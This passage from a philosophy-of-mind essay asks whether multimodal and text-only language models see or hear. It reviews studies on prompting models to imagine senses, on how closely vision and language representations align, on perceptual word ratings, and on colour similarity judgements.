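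The difference in format may be larger than he suggests. Gemma receives a square of 48 by 48 pixels as one vector. If someone typed out the square's 6,912 values and each took one token, the network would receive 6,912 vectors, and the red value of one pixel would be 144 places away from the red value of the pixel below it. The network's early states would differ greatly between the two formats, which favours the answer based on functional roles. But a powerful enough model might convert the typed values into something like the vectors it computes from pixels. The difference would then disappear in later layers, which would favour Chalmers's preferred answer. Researchers could test this by giving one network the same image in both formats and comparing its states layer by layer.

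If the objector thinks content alone makes an experience visual, he should agree with Chalmers, since both formats carry the same information about the image. If he thinks, like Lycan, that how a system represents something also matters, he can say that only the pixels give the network a visual state.

### Telling a text-only model to see or hear

Text-only models contain information about how things look and sound, and a simple instruction can bring out either kind. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave 1,024 captions of pictures from Wikipedia and 975 captions of sound clips to Qwen3-32B, a text-only model. They asked it to imagine seeing what the caption described, asked it to imagine hearing it, or gave it neither instruction. The model then wrote 128 tokens, and the researchers averaged its internal vectors to get one vector for each caption.

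They compared these vectors with those of DINOv2, which had learned only from images, and BEATs, which had learned only from sounds. For each caption, they found the ten other captions with the closest vectors in Qwen3. They then found the ten pictures closest to the caption's own picture in DINOv2 and counted how many items were on both lists. The score was the fraction of the ten that matched, so three matches gave 0.3. The instruction to see raised the overlap with DINOv2 and lowered the overlap with BEATs, while the instruction to hear did the opposite.

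One caption described a Thai dish of fried rice in an omelette. With no instruction, the model wrote about where people eat the dish, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. When instructed to see, it wrote about the rice, the omelette and the toppings, and the neighbours included other plates of food. The overlap fell when the researchers removed the sensory words from the model's text, and also when they added ten random visual words to the original captions. The descriptions therefore had to fit the things described.

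When the smaller Qwen3-14B answered yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone, asking it to imagine seeing the scene also raised its overall score slightly, from 64.78 to 67.14.

The simplest explanation is that the instruction made the model write about appearances, so things that look alike got similar descriptions. Descriptions written by a person would probably have grouped the dishes in the same way. This fits the finding that the instructions lowered the overlap when the researchers used the model's vectors from before it had written anything. The experiment shows that the network can organise the same captions by sight or by sound, but it gives no reason to think that the network sees or hears.

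The agreement with vision networks is also fairly coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) used the same measure to compare DINOv2 with a different language model. The overlap in neighbours was 0.135 among 1,024 Wikipedia items, but only 0.008 among 15 million items from another collection. The larger collection makes the test stricter because the ten nearest items are much closer matches. Two networks trained on the same kind of data still agreed under this test. Koepke and colleagues conclude that language and vision networks share broad categories but organise the details differently. For example, a vision network may put a car next to another car in the same pose, while a language model puts it next to one of the same make.

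In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, with Qwen3-8B on the 1,024 Wikipedia items. The highest overlap was 0.143, where chance is about 0.01. The overlap between two vision networks was 0.538, and between two language networks it was about 0.5. This suggests that learning from pictures gives a network a structure that learning from text only partly reproduces. Some of the gap may come from the captions, which leave out most of what is in a picture. With careful, detailed captions for a different set of pictures, the overlap between vision and language networks exceeded 0.3 but was still well below 0.5.

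### Rating words by the senses

If receiving images or sound helped a model understand the senses, it might agree more with people about which words go with which sense. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) asked several OpenAI models to rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly people experience what each of 3,611 words refers to through each of six senses. GPT-3.5 accepts only text, GPT-4 also accepts images, and GPT-4o accepts audio and video as well. The table gives the correlation between each model's ratings and people's, and the average correlation between the ratings of two groups of ten people.

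| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Sensations inside the body | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

GPT-4o was no better than GPT-4 at rating how strongly words relate to hearing, although it could process sound, and it was much worse for sight. Neither model could receive tastes or smells as input, yet for those senses both models' ratings matched people's about as closely as people's ratings matched one another's. The ratings therefore seem to depend mainly on what the models learned from text about how people experience things. GPT-3.5 did much worse, but it is also thought to be far smaller than GPT-4, so we can't attribute the difference to the lack of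 pictures. OpenAI has since replaced all three models, and newer ones might give different ratings.

### Colours without eyes

GPT-4 also reproduced people's judgements about colour closely. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the same 93 colours that their human participants had compared. Each model received the colours as written codes, such as FF0000 for pure red. The researchers then matched the models' colours to people's using only the similarity ratings, as they had when comparing groups of people. GPT-4 matched people with typical colour vision on 91.4 percent of the colours and GPT-3.5 on 11.8 percent, while chance was about 1 percent. GPT-4's match was slightly worse when it received patches of colour instead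 of codes.

GPT-4 can't have got this result just by calculating distances between the colour codes. Distances in RGB, the system the codes use, matched people's judgements on only 5.4 percent of the colours. Distances in LAB, a colour space designed so that distances correspond to differences people see, matched on only 4.3 percent.

But such a match isn't enough for seeing colours. A printed table of people's average ratings would match those ratings perfectly without seeing anything. The colour-blind participants, who do see colours, matched people with typical vision far less well than GPT-4 did.

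GPT-4's answers also don't show how it represents colours internally. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) gave six smaller models descriptions of colours and compared the distances between the models' vectors, layer by layer, with distances in LAB. For everyday and figurative descriptions, the agreement was weak, at most about 0.2 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It peaked in the early layers and had fallen by about 80 percent by the last one. Peak agreement was three to four times as high for descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", as for descriptions without one, such as "dull teal". Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learned how people talk about colours more than how colours look.

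This is compatible with the result for GPT-4, because the models, the measure and the descriptions were all different. Some of the models were already out of date when the study appeared, since Gemma 4 had succeeded Gemma 2 and Qwen3 had succeeded Qwen2.5. A poor fit with LAB also doesn't mean that the information is missing. A simple classifier using an early layer of Mistral-7B could tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7 percent accuracy.

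### The reply applied to a network

Premise 1, that what happens inside a system does not settle whether its content is visual or auditory, is plausible for a single vector in Gemma, since no one could tell from its 3,840 numbers whether they came from a picture or a recording. It is less plausible for the whole network, because someone who studied all the weights could discover that it handles two kinds of input differently, though she might still not know which was visual. Lerchner could support premise 3, that the mapping depends on an observer, by pointing out that engineers decided which weights would receive pixels and which would receive sound. But if someone sent 6,912 pressure readings through the weights for pixels, the network would probably describe a picture that didn't exist, and no one could correct the mistake by interpreting its vectors differently. Premise 4 implies that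 if an engineer fed in a photograph's vectors without using the photograph, any experience the network had would be the same as if it had received the photograph. It doesn't imply that a typed list of the photograph's pixel values would also produce the same experience, because the list and the photograph put the network in different internal states.
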